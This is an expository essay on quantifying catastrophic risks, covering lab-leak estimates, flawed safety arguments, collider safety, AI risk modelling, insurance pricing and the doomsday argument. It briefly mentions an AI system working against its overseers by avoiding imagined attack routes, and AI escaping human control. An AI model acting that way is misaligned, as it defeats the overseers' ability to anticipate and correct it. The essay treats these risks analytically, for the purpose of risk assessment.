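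Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging point is that drugs and quarantine are not independent safeguards, because both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If somebody notices every exposure, multiplying Fouchier's factors for the two gives a 500-fold reduction in risk (5 × 100). If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the average risk falls only about tenfold, however well the drugs and quarantine work in the other nine cases. They cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, either believing it was harmless or not knowing that it contained a dangerous flu virus. The secure laboratory's precautions could not protect the workers who received the material.

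Other estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, got 3 in 100,000 from the same kind of model. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%.

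The size of the disagreement matters for policy. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on such altered bird flu viruses in 2017. If they continued for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would imply a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic, while Fouchier's upper figure would imply about 4 in a billion. The article also lists escapes of other germs, including smallpox in Birmingham in 1978 and SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These escapes are evidence about the first step of the model, and investigators can collect more by testing workers for unnoticed infections. Breaking the risk into steps showed which inputs the two sides disagreed about and which of them further data could settle, though this method doesn't guarantee agreement.

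### When the argument itself may be wrong

Fouchier's result is a probability of less than 1 in 33 billion a year, provided that his reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated risk has this condition attached. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

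A report gives only P(X | A). Suppose it puts a risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

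The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. The same possibility of a flaw would barely change a calculated risk of 10%. The correction also tends to raise small figures, because almost any other value is higher than a calculated risk of one in a billion.

As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a model of retractions in medical journals, that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because the theory is inadequate, the model leaves out something important, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive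 decay heats it. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they had predicted.

Mistakes in calculation are common even in serious work. Lipsitch and Inglesby give the lowest death toll of a laboratory-made pandemic as 2 million. Their inputs are a world population of 7 billion, of whom at least 24% catch the virus and at least 1% of those die, which comes to about 17 million. (Their probability of a pandemic is unaffected.)

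So there is some evidence for P(not A). There is much less for P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. In the example above, the result changes as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

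Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake in showing that a bridge will stand, the bridge will usually stand anyway. We could count how often bridges fall after such mistakes, but for a catastrophe with no precedent, somebody has to judge how likely it is if the safety argument is flawed.

### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists thought the laws of physics almost certainly ruled this out, but two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years, and the Moon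 and the stars are still there. From this evidence, one group, Dar and colleagues, calculated that the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was less than 2 in 100 million.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to the conclusions people drew from such figures. The figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million corresponds to an average of 120 deaths, and Kent thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from the other group, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to an average of 60,000 deaths.

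He also found a clear error in the claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allows, the collider would probably destroy the Earth in that time.

Kent compared these bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. An equally strict policy for an accident that would kill everyone would have to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵. One can dispute that standard because it ignores the benefits of the research. The bounds also rest on assumptions about how strangelets would form, move and interact, and Kent separately complained that neither group had said how confident it was in them.

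To quantify that confidence, Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Suppose again that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument failed. The overall risk is then 3 in a million, which is 150 times the published bound and corresponds to 18,000 expected deaths. If the risk would instead be one in a billion, the possibility of an error adds almost nothing to the risk. We can't use the cosmic rays to decide between these two figures, because both assume that the argument from cosmic rays has failed.

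The safety argument for RHIC did contain a flaw. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored survivorship bias. They repaired it with an argument based on when the Earth formed, and Kent replied that this also contained a basic error.

A second argument helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might make tiny black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense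 stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, all three would fail only one time in a million. But these three rely on some of the same physics, so a mistake in that physics could undermine all of them. Kent makes the same point about RHIC, where the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the theory they were meant to support.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment. If its argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the risk of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that established this. A physicist might answer that 0.15% is absurdly high for a disaster that would need several unsupported hypotheses to be true at once. That may be right, but it is a prior based on general views about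 physics. The LHC's record since high-energy collisions began in 2010 can't replace that prior, because by the rule of three, 16 years without disaster exclude only yearly risks above about 19%.

### Trees for AI

Researchers have recently tried to apply these tools to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as mapping the paths from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal might obtain a capable AI system, use it to break into a power company, get past the company's remaining defences and cause a blackout that spreads.

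Touzet and colleagues found that published work rarely covers the whole chain. Most estimates measure what an AI system can do in tests. A test might show that the system can write an attack program, but not how many criminals would use it or how much damage they would do. Such a score is only one of the inputs needed to calculate the risk at the top of the tree. Published estimates also tend to leave out dependencies between events. This could matter a great deal for AI, since if a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, both may have the same fault.

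The paper calls the field "still in its infancy". One difficulty is that developers train an AI system on data and can't fully explain how it works. They therefore can't list its components and look up how often each one fails, as engineers can with a reactor, which they design from parts whose functions they know.

Nine months later, Jackson and colleagues see the same obstacle, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The classical methods assume that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is hard for a general-purpose system that people use in countless ways. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. The first is to build separate scenarios and estimate the risk of each. The second is to use a **Bayesian network**, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram makes dependencies explicit and lets analysts update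 the whole network when they learn something about one part. But analysts still need probabilities to put into the network, and where there are no data, they have to ask experts for them.

A third method, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, gives bands of risk instead of single figures and requires assessors to record their assumptions. None of these methods is an accepted standard yet, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues don't offer a complete quantitative model of any AI risk, and they list model validation as an open problem. They mainly cover the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only part of the risk that people lose control of AI. Analysts can estimate some steps of a cyberattack from records of past attacks, but no records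 exist for the later steps in a chain where an AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

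## How insurers price risks without loss records

An insurer with no past claims to go on must still quote a price or refuse the business, whereas an analyst can leave one step of an estimate blank and say so. Insurers in this position set prices using models and imagined disasters, and they write contracts that limit how much a wrong estimate can cost them.

### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed eight criteria for whether a private insurer can cover a risk: the randomness of losses, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, the exposure, the gap between what customer and insurer know, the premium, the limits on cover, and public policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses these to six. The table applies the six to car crashes and to an unprecedented catastrophe that strikes many policyholders at once and has no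 upper limit on its cost.

| Criterion | Car crashes | Unprecedented, correlated, unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Pass | Depends on the cause, since an attacker chooses when to strike |
| The insurer can assess their probability and size | Pass | Fail |
| Losses are independent | Mostly pass | Fail |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Pass | Fail |
| Customers can afford a premium that pays the insurer | Pass | Usually fail, because of the three failures above |
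| Nobody causes losses on purpose, or takes less care because insurance will pay | Mostly pass | Depends on the customer |

Insurers have a remedy for most of these failures. A cap on the payout limits the insurer's loss. An exclusion, a clause that removes a named danger from the policy, can remove losses that would all occur at once. A state backstop, under which the government pays the largest claims, makes the premium affordable. Each remedy makes the insurer less dependent on the missing probability, though none supplies it.

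### Terrorism after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan explain in *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (Cato Institute, 2005) that past losses had been small and largely uncorrelated. Even the 1993 World Trade Center bombing didn't change the practice. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers about $32.5 billion, nearly twice the cost of Hurricane Andrew, the previous record.

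Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterward, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. If we treat each premium as the expected loss on a policy that pays out in full or not at all, the implied yearly chance of an attack on the airport rose from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 22. It is hard to believe that anyone's estimate of the danger had risen 276-fold.

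An earlier article from the Cato Institute describes such jumps as a puzzle, because after a shock insurers often charge far more than their best estimate of the new expected loss, or refuse to sell cover. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan give several reasons. The 2001 attacks had used up much of the reinsurers' capital, so few of them would share the risk. Earlier studies had also found that actuaries and underwriters (the people who decide whether to accept a risk and on what terms) recommend much higher premiums when a probability is ambiguous. After the attacks, many insurers considered only how much they could lose and ignored how likely the loss was.

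By early 2002, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from every commercial policy except workers' compensation. Builders and property companies complained that lenders were holding up projects for lack of cover. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to pay most of a very large loss. Under the terms for 2005, an insurer paid claims up to 15% of its previous year's premiums, and the government paid 90% of anything above that, until the total reached $100 billion. For the insurer AIG, that 15% was $3.25 billion. If AIG had faced $10 billion in claims from an attack, it would have paid $3.25 billion plus a tenth of the remaining $6.75 billion, or about $3.9 billion. The government charged nothing in advance, though it could recover part of the money afterwards through a surcharge on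 policies.

The Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Gauge Risks of Terrorism* reported that in 2003, with the backstop in place, the owner of a 150-million-dollar skyscraper in a big city could expect to pay about 10,000 dollars a year for terrorism cover. O'Hare had earlier received a quote of 690 times that price for the same amount of cover. Much of the gap must come from who would pay after an attack and how frightened the insurers were, though an airport and an office tower are also different targets.

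### The size of a loss and the chance of it

Insurers turned to catastrophe models to replace claims records. Each model lists many possible events, each with a yearly rate. For each event, it estimates the damage to insured buildings and people, then applies the policy terms. An older terrorism model from the firm RMS covers 35 types of attack, from conventional bombs to nuclear weapons. Its results are exceedance probabilities. For example, a "100-year loss" of $100 million means a 1% chance each year of losing at least that much.

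Suppose an insurer's model had only three events:

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | 1 in 50 | 1 billion dollars | 20 million |
| Coordinated bombs | 1 in 200 | 10 billion | 50 million |
| Anthrax over New York | 1 in 2,000 | 60 billion | 30 million |

The average loss is 100 million dollars a year, and the yearly chance of losing at least 10 billion is 1 in 200 plus 1 in 2,000, or about 1 in 182. These rates are invented, but the firm published a range of 30 to 90 billion dollars for the insured cost of a large anthrax attack on New York. Across that range, the total average loss varies only from 85 to 115 million dollars a year. If the yearly rate of such attacks instead ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, the total varies from 73 to 370 million.

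Modellers can estimate hurricane rates from long records and physics. Rates of terrorist attacks are harder to estimate because terrorists change their targets when the old ones are protected, and governments keep much of what they know about terrorists secret. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan therefore concluded that terrorism models were designed mainly to show what an insurer could lose, and were poorly suited to estimating how likely a given attack was.

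In its annual data collection, the US Treasury asks insurers in the terrorism programme to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, but not its likelihood. The scenario changes every year, according to the Treasury's notice in the Federal Register (2026). *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in full. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal, explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta. A wind of 5 to 10 miles an hour carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east, over a quarter-circle whose edges the Treasury describes by neighbourhood. Each insurer must estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and the medical costs of workers in the area.

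An insurer can estimate most of what it would owe after a given attack from its own files, because it knows which buildings it covers, how many people work in them and what the policies promise. It still has to guess some things, such as how long the area would stay closed. But the Treasury can add up the insurers' estimates and learn whether the industry could pay, without anyone deciding whether the attack has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

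Specifying the exact street corner makes the loss easier to estimate, but it would make the probability harder to estimate if the Treasury did ask for one. The chance of that bomb exploding at that corner on that morning is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to decide which class of attacks the scenario represents. The class could be caesium bombs anywhere in Atlanta, caesium bombs in any American city, or all radioactive attacks. These classes have very different rates, so the underwriter would again face the reference class problem when choosing among them.

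### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Insurers seem to do better with dangers they have thought about. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares how they fared with several kinds of catastrophe. Life insurers include pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Cyber insurers had not considered that a pandemic would send whole companies home to work on insecure computers, and their claims surged. Trout's distinction is between risks that insurers know about but find hard to quantify and risks that never occurred to them. (The life insurers also had records of earlier epidemics, so their success isn't due to foresight alone.)

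Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the Treasury's exercise to AI and add an estimate of probability. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Loss records cover only the first group. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, where analysts can try to price them.

In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for poisons that are cheap to make from common ingredients. He makes five vials of a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. One team would write such scenarios, and a separate community of underwriters would estimate how often each kind of event should happen and how much it would cost. The scenario team would then combine these estimates with the record of real events,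 publish the result and write the next scenario.

To combine them, Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a steady rate λ and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ × t. This is the motor insurer's frequency times severity, with underwriters' opinions in place of claims wherever the event is imaginary. (The full version also includes gradual losses, which the exercise ignores.)

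Suppose that observed kinds of catastrophe happen once a decade and cost 2 billion dollars, an average of 200 million a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined kind would happen once in 200 years and cost 60 billion, which adds 300 million a year and brings the total to 500 million. An analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise might still notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. According to the paper, her estimate is then off by

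(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

If π is 0.2, she arrives at 260 million and is 240 million too low.

But her estimate is too low only by comparison with the underwriters' estimate. If the true rate of the imagined catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 years, it adds 3 million a year and the right total is 203 million. Her 260 million is then much closer than their 500 million. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero, and it concedes that there is no "reality check" without a real catastrophe. The conclusion that speculation improves the estimate therefore depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average, which a sceptic would question first.

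Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart so that frightening stories don't inflate the probabilities. Someone who has spent weeks making an attack seem plausible will find it harder to call it nearly impossible than an underwriter who receives the finished text. This is sensible advice for any organisation that writes scenarios. In the mathematics, however, the benefit comes from assuming that the underwriters' errors about the rate get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The errors could just as easily get larger, since the largest disasters have the least evidence.

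Two further assumptions matter for extreme risks. The average loss must be finite, but it isn't on Cirillo and Taleb's uncapped curves for wars and epidemics. Catastrophes must also occur independently, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one successful attack may prompt others and that a power grid failure would spread to transport and finance. They add that an AI system working against its overseers might avoid the routes people had imagined, so some scenarios may have to stay secret.

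The scenarios are useful even without an agreed estimate of λ. The subway story shows where someone could interrupt the attack, such as when the terrorist asks for the recipe or looks for a laboratory. A government could act at those points without settling whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Carpenter argued in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026) that the federal government should run the Treasury's terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. That exercise is a good precedent for estimating costs but not probabilities. Insurers already know which hospitals, power companies and banks they cover, so they could estimate their losses from a prescribed attack on those customers, as they did for Atlanta.

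### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Leung and colleagues compared 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now cover AI failures by name. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against model drift, in which an AI system becomes less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data. Armilla covers false statements that AI systems make up, and Coalition covers the response to deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people. Other insurers are adding exclusions, including a standard clause from the data company Verisk that removes claims "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies. The comparison uses public statements, many of them marketing, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

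*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was in "silent" cover. A silent policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, so the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. American insurers were in the same position with terrorism before 2001. Trout and several co-authors work for a company that insures AI, which gives them a reason to want more explicit cover.

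Insurance for AI agents is hard to price even when the likely losses are small. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a claims record is out of date almost as soon as an insurer collects it. They suggest that insurers use test results as "quasi-actuarial data", along with the safeguards a customer has installed and how much the customer uses AI. They compared public reports of incidents with measures of use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious.

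In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) state that AI agents have no completed claim histories yet, so they used several substitutes. They simulated 25,000 tasks for different kinds of customer, studied 1,000 real records of a coding agent's actions, and took categories of loss from 10,037 cyber incidents. Experts checked 300 of the labels produced by the researchers' rules and accepted 295. In the simulation, pricing each task by what the agent did and what it could damage cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. But the researchers' own rules generated the losses being predicted, so this doesn't show how well the method would predict real claims.

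Insurers should soon be able to check these prices against real claims for common accidents, such as a deleted database. Those claims will be less help in pricing a fault that affects many customers at once. Three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business uses, so a defect in one model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below about 50 billion dollars and almost none above that. For larger catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, bonds whose buyers lose their money if a catastrophe occurs, and government backstops. They also want formal AI catastrophe scenarios, possibly through the Treasury's terrorism programme.

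### Reading a probability from a price

People sometimes suggest letting the market settle how likely a catastrophe is, since an insurer that gets it wrong loses money. To recover a probability from a premium, one has to remove everything else in it. Xu and colleagues use a formula of a common type:

premium = (1 + a) × expected loss + b × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Suppose an insurer sets its premium at (1 + a) times the expected loss, plus b times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The first term includes an ordinary margin, a, and the second pays for the capital the insurer must hold against a very bad year. If a policy pays 100 million dollars when a disaster happens and nothing otherwise, and the yearly probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is 1 million and the average over the worst 5% of cases is 20 million. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the premium is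 1.3 + 2 = 3.3 million. Someone who sees only the premium and assumes the same a would infer a probability of 2.5% if they took b to be zero, but 0.45% if they took it to be 0.3.

In an established line of insurance, past claims show how large the margin is. Cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, so dividing their prices by about three gives the average cost of claims that year. For a disaster that hasn't happened, claims are zero every year whatever its probability. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) cites a Treasury estimate that insurers have received 68.3 billion dollars in terrorism premiums. The absence of another attack on the scale of 2001 doesn't show that they overcharged, because by the rule of three, 25 years without one are consistent with a yearly chance of up to 12%. According to the same report,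 30% to 35% of terrorism cover still carries no separate charge, which doesn't mean that the risk to those customers is zero.

Nuclear power offers the best case for trusting insurers' prices. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. That was 50 times as often as Rasmussen's team had calculated for a core melt. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, which Trout takes as evidence of their foresight. But the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have based their premiums on the American record of one partial melt in roughly 400 reactor-years. Their rate also implies about 50 cases of serious core damage worldwide by now, far more than have occurred, though plants have become safer.

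Comparing the prices of similar policies is more informative than looking at one price alone. American nuclear insurers inspect each site and charge more for those they consider riskier, and Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports. The margin, the cap and the backstop are much the same for every site, so differences in price are more likely to reflect differences in risk. These price differences show which reactors the insurers think are more dangerous, but not how dangerous any of them is.

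For the largest catastrophes, the price can also be far too low. An insurer with 5 billion dollars of capital and a 1% yearly chance of a 50-billion-dollar loss has an expected loss of 500 million a year. But its owners can lose only their 5 billion before the company fails, so their own expected loss is about 50 million. A competitor that ignores the other 450 million can undercut a careful insurer for decades. An insurance policy against human extinction, like a bet on it, could never pay out, so a company that sold one would break even at a premium of zero, whether the probability of extinction was 10% or one in a billion. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction.

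## Deriving a probability from philosophical premises alone

The probability of human extinction can't be estimated from insurance prices, but several philosophers and physicists have tried to estimate it by reasoning, with hardly any data. According to the doomsday argument, their best-known attempt, humanity is probably much nearer its end than ordinary evidence suggests.

### What the axioms leave open

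The theory of probability rests on three axioms. No probability is negative, the probability of something certain is 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These rules fix many relations between probabilities. If A entails B, for example, then B happens either with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

The last term can't be negative, so A is never more probable than B.

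A person can coherently assign 10% to extinction caused by AI and 12% to extinction from any cause, or 0.001% and 0.002%, or 90% and 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the axioms assign 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible, but otherwise don't determine which probabilities to start with. Definitions and other conceptual truths only add more relations between probabilities. Shackel writes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, "We can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing."

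To say how large a probability is, a forecaster therefore needs a further premise, which could be a known chance, a judgement or a symmetry, meaning a reason to treat several possibilities alike. Known chances, such as the 1/6 chance of rolling a four, come from data or physics. If the premise is a judgement, the number comes from that judgement. That leaves symmetry.

### The principle of indifference

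The usual symmetry premise is the **principle of indifference**, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Under this principle, if someone knows of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, each has the same probability. It works well for a prize hidden behind one of three doors, giving each door a probability of 1/3.

The principle of indifference fails in a simple example because it gives different probabilities for the same event. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and nobody knows anything else about them. Indifference about side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is shorter than half a foot. A cube with a side that short also has faces with an area under 1/4 of a square foot, and indifference about area gives 1/4. It also has a volume under 1/8 of a cubic foot, and indifference about volume gives 1/8. Indifference about the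 side length raised to a positive power k gives (1/2)ᵏ, so choosing k can produce any probability between 0 and 1.

The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose a forecaster claims to know nothing about when humanity will end, except for the limits in the table:

| What she is indifferent about | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|
| The number of years left, up to a million | 0.01% |
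| The order of magnitude of the years left, from one year to a million | 33% |
| The yearly risk, from 0 to 1 | 99% |

The last row uses the prior that Laplace applied to the sunrise, before counting any years of survival. If she finds 99% absurd, she is relying on what she knows about the world, and the principle was supposed to work without that knowledge.

A similar example from physics involves two particles, each of which can be in either of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and the principle of indifference gives a 1/2 chance that both are in the same state. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and the chance is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the chance is 0. Photons follow the 2/3 rule and electrons follow the 0 rule. No known particle follows the 1/2 rule, although it may look the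 most natural. Physicists needed experiments to find out which possibilities to treat as equally likely.

### Jaynes and the straws

Objective Bayesians hold that a given body of evidence supports only one set of credences, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference for them. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that people should be indifferent between problems rather than events. If two problems leave a person in the same state of knowledge, she should give both the same answer.

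He tested the idea on a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published in the 1880s. If someone draws a chord (a straight line across a circle) at random, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/2 if every distance between the chord and the centre is equally likely. It is 1/3 if every point on the circumference is equally likely to be an end of the chord, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

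Jaynes imagined tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly smaller or slightly to the left. The assumption behind 1/3 can hold for only one size of circle, and the assumption behind 1/4 stops holding when the circle moves, which leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched his prediction.

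This is a success for reasoning from symmetry, but Jaynes acknowledged its limits. He accepted that nobody can predict with certainty from "pure thought" what a real experiment will produce, since a precise machine could toss straws in any pattern. His prediction worked because of the empirical fact that people can't aim a straw well enough to favour one circle over its neighbour. Choosing chords by spinning a pointer twice and joining the two points on the rim would give a probability of 1/3. Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's, so the paradox still refutes the general principle.

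Jaynes also admitted that he couldn't solve a similar puzzle about wine. Suppose a glass holds a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Treating all possible shares of wine as equally likely gives 1/2, but treating all possible ratios of water to wine as equally likely gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer can be consistent with all its symmetries. A question about the date of extinction looks much more like the wine problem than the straw problem, because nobody can point to a physical process that determines the right scale.

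His other proposal, the principle of **maximum entropy**, applies when a person knows something but not enough. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what a person knows. If she knows only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of 1/6. If she also learns that its long-run average is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, the probabilities increase from face to face, from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

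If someone knows only the average wait for an event, the principle of maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution for the time until it happens. With an average of 1,000 years, the chance of the event within a century is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. With an average of 100,000 years, it is 0.1%. The principle determines the shape of the distribution, but for extinction somebody still has to supply the average. That average is a constraint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no general theory of which constraints to impose.

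Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because a completely ignorant person would have the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its parts. Other philosophers would use an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. With no evidence, the range runs from 0 to 1, which accurately reflects the ignorance but doesn't help a planner.

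### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter discovered the doomsday argument and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Apart from a prior, its only empirical input is a rough count of how many humans have ever been born.

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces the argument with a thought experiment. A hundred people sit in separate cubicles, 90 of which are blue on the outside and 10 red. Each person should presumably be 90% confident of being in a blue one, and if everyone bets on blue, 90% of them win. The general rule, called the **self-sampling assumption**, is that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers.

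Now imagine cubicles numbered from 1 to 100. A fair coin toss determines whether there are people in all of them or only in the first ten. You find that you are in number 7. The chance of this was 1 in 10 if there are ten people and 1 in 100 if there are a hundred, so by Bayes' rule the probability that there are only ten people rises from 50% to 91%.

Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, applies the same reasoning to humanity. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either humanity ends fairly soon, after a total of 200 billion people, or it spreads through the galaxy and the total is 200 trillion. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids leads you to give the smaller total a prior of 5%. You then consider your birth rank, your place in the order in which humans have been born, which is roughly 100 billion. On the self-sampling assumption, the chance of having exactly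 that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The probability of the small total is now

0.05 × (1 / 200 billion) / [0.05 × (1 / 200 billion) + 0.95 × (1 / 200 trillion)] = 0.98.

The probability therefore rises from 5% to 98%. The exact rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, so Bostrom's figure of 60 billion gives the same answer.

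The argument multiplies the prior odds of the smaller total by 1,000, the ratio between the two totals, but it doesn't supply those prior odds. A prior of one in a million would rise to only 0.1%, and Leslie stressed that the argument shifts probabilities without showing that doom is near. The factor also depends on which totals one compares. If the larger total is 2 trillion, the factor is 10 and a prior of 5% rises only to 34%.

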